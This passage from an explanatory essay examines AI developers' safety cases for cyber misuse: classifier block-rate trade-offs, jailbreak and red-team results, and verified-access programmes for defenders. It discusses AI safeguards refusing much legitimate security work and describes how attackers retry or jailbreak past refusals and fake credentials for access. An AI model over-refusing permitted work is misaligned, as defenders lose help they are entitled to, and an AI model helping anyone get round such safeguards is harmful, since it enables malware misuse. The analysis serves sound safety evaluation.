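The conclusion can also go out of date. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch for new kinds of attack after release and revise the safety case when they find one. This works less well for open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once released, so the original safety case has to cover attacks that might emerge later.

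Astra had the skills in question, so OpenAI could not have used an argument from inability. Its case for release instead depended on safeguards preventing people from misusing those skills, which Goemans and colleagues call a control argument. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, OpenAI described safety cases as a goal it was still working towards, and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it described layers of protection at each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

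### Missed attacks and wrongful blocks

If a company relies on safeguards to justify releasing a model, it has to measure what share of harmful requests they block and what share of legitimate requests they block by mistake. Either rate is easy to improve by making the other worse. For example, a classifier that blocked every request would stop all requests for malware, but it would also block every legitimate request.

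Anthropic accepts more wrongful blocks so that it misses fewer attacks. It uses a safety margin that lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe. Anthropic can adjust this margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a model receives 10,000 requests about security, of which 100 are for malware and 9,900 are legitimate.

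| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Malware requests blocked | 80 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 198 of 9,900 (2%) | 1,485 of 9,900 (15%) |
| Share of all blocks that stopped malware | 29% | 6% |

The wide margin blocks 18 more malware requests and 1,287 more legitimate ones, or about 72 legitimate requests for every extra malware request. This might be justified if even one of the 18 answers would have helped someone build a self-spreading attack, but not if they would only have contained variants that an old mutation engine could produce. The right size for the margin therefore depends on uplift, which neither block rate measures.

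Attackers can also try again. If each try had an independent chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 67% chance of getting at least one answer in five tries with the narrow margin, compared with about 10% with the wide margin. Real tries aren't independent, and banning the account after the second try would greatly change these odds, which is a good reason to test the layers together as well as one at a time.

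### What the published block rates cover

In the clearest published result for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts that OpenAI's attacking models wrote to get around refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% for GPT-5.5. These results exclude the classifiers that protect the public versions, so an attacker would find the complete system harder to get past.

The improvement is probably real, but the comparison favors Astra because the prompts targeted weaknesses in earlier models. Astra might also have learned to resist one particular attacker. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training. The prompts are also much harder than normal traffic, so 91.5% isn't an estimate of how often Astra refuses an ordinary request for malware.

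The 91.5% score also covers cybersecurity in general, not malware specifically. A model could help with every malware request in the test and still score 91.5% if those requests made up no more than 8.5% of the total. OpenAI's broader evaluation of cybersecurity safety averages results across different sources of test data, such as chats and simulated agent tasks, and doesn't separate malware from other attacks either.

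OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Some of that increase may consist of wrongful blocks, because "potentially harmful" activity may include a good deal of legitimate security work, and OpenAI warned that the safeguards could inconvenience harmless users.

The biology results are a better model for reporting. In a SecureBio test that OpenAI describes, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Readers can weigh the extra protection against the rise in wrongful refusals from 1% to 4.7%. The same two measures for malware requests would be more useful than any of the cybersecurity figures above.

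Jailbreak tests of Astra are also weaker evidence about malware than about attacks on browsers. Four private red-teaming organisations tried to get round the model's safeguards before release, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. For cybersecurity, OpenAI judged severity partly by how well the jailbroken model did on ExploitBench, which consists of attacks on browser flaws. A jailbreak that unlocked only skilled malware writing might do badly on that test and so not meet the criteria.

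### Defenders and verified access

Many of the people these safeguards wrongly block are defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. A malware analyst has to show the model malicious code, and an authorised tester has to make the same requests as an attacker. If criminals can get equivalent help elsewhere, a refusal may slow only the defender.

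OpenAI accepts part of this objection. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than Sol overall. But the company expected its safeguards to hinder security work more at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might also interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security.

The companies' main answer is verified access. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the two tiers of OpenAI's programme, Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and covers analysing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red covers authorised security testing and gives access to models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI introduced the newest of these models in November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and also trained it to stay within the limits a researcher sets.

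OpenAI's figures for Daybreak Blue give some idea of how much legitimate work the ordinary safeguards prevent. Astra completed 7.4% of a set of red-team tasks with standard access and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue, so safeguards rather than a lack of skill must account for most of the failures under standard access. Its completion rate for writing code that demonstrates a flaw is exploitable rose from 2.4% to 92%. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for malware analysis.

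Verified users still face limits. Under the Daybreak Blue tier, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI considers this consistent with keeping safeguards on activities outside the tier's scope. A team that wants malware variants to test its own detector would presumably need Daybreak Red, since Blue's description includes analysing malware but not writing it.

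Verification also has weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that applicants can fake credentials, trusted people can change jobs, and an insider at a legitimate organisation can misuse the access. Checking everyone by hand is slow, and small organisations may be excluded because they lack the staff to meet strict requirements. Criminals could also take over a verified account, which is presumably why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also keeps monitoring verified users, so it could still cut off a criminal who took over an account.
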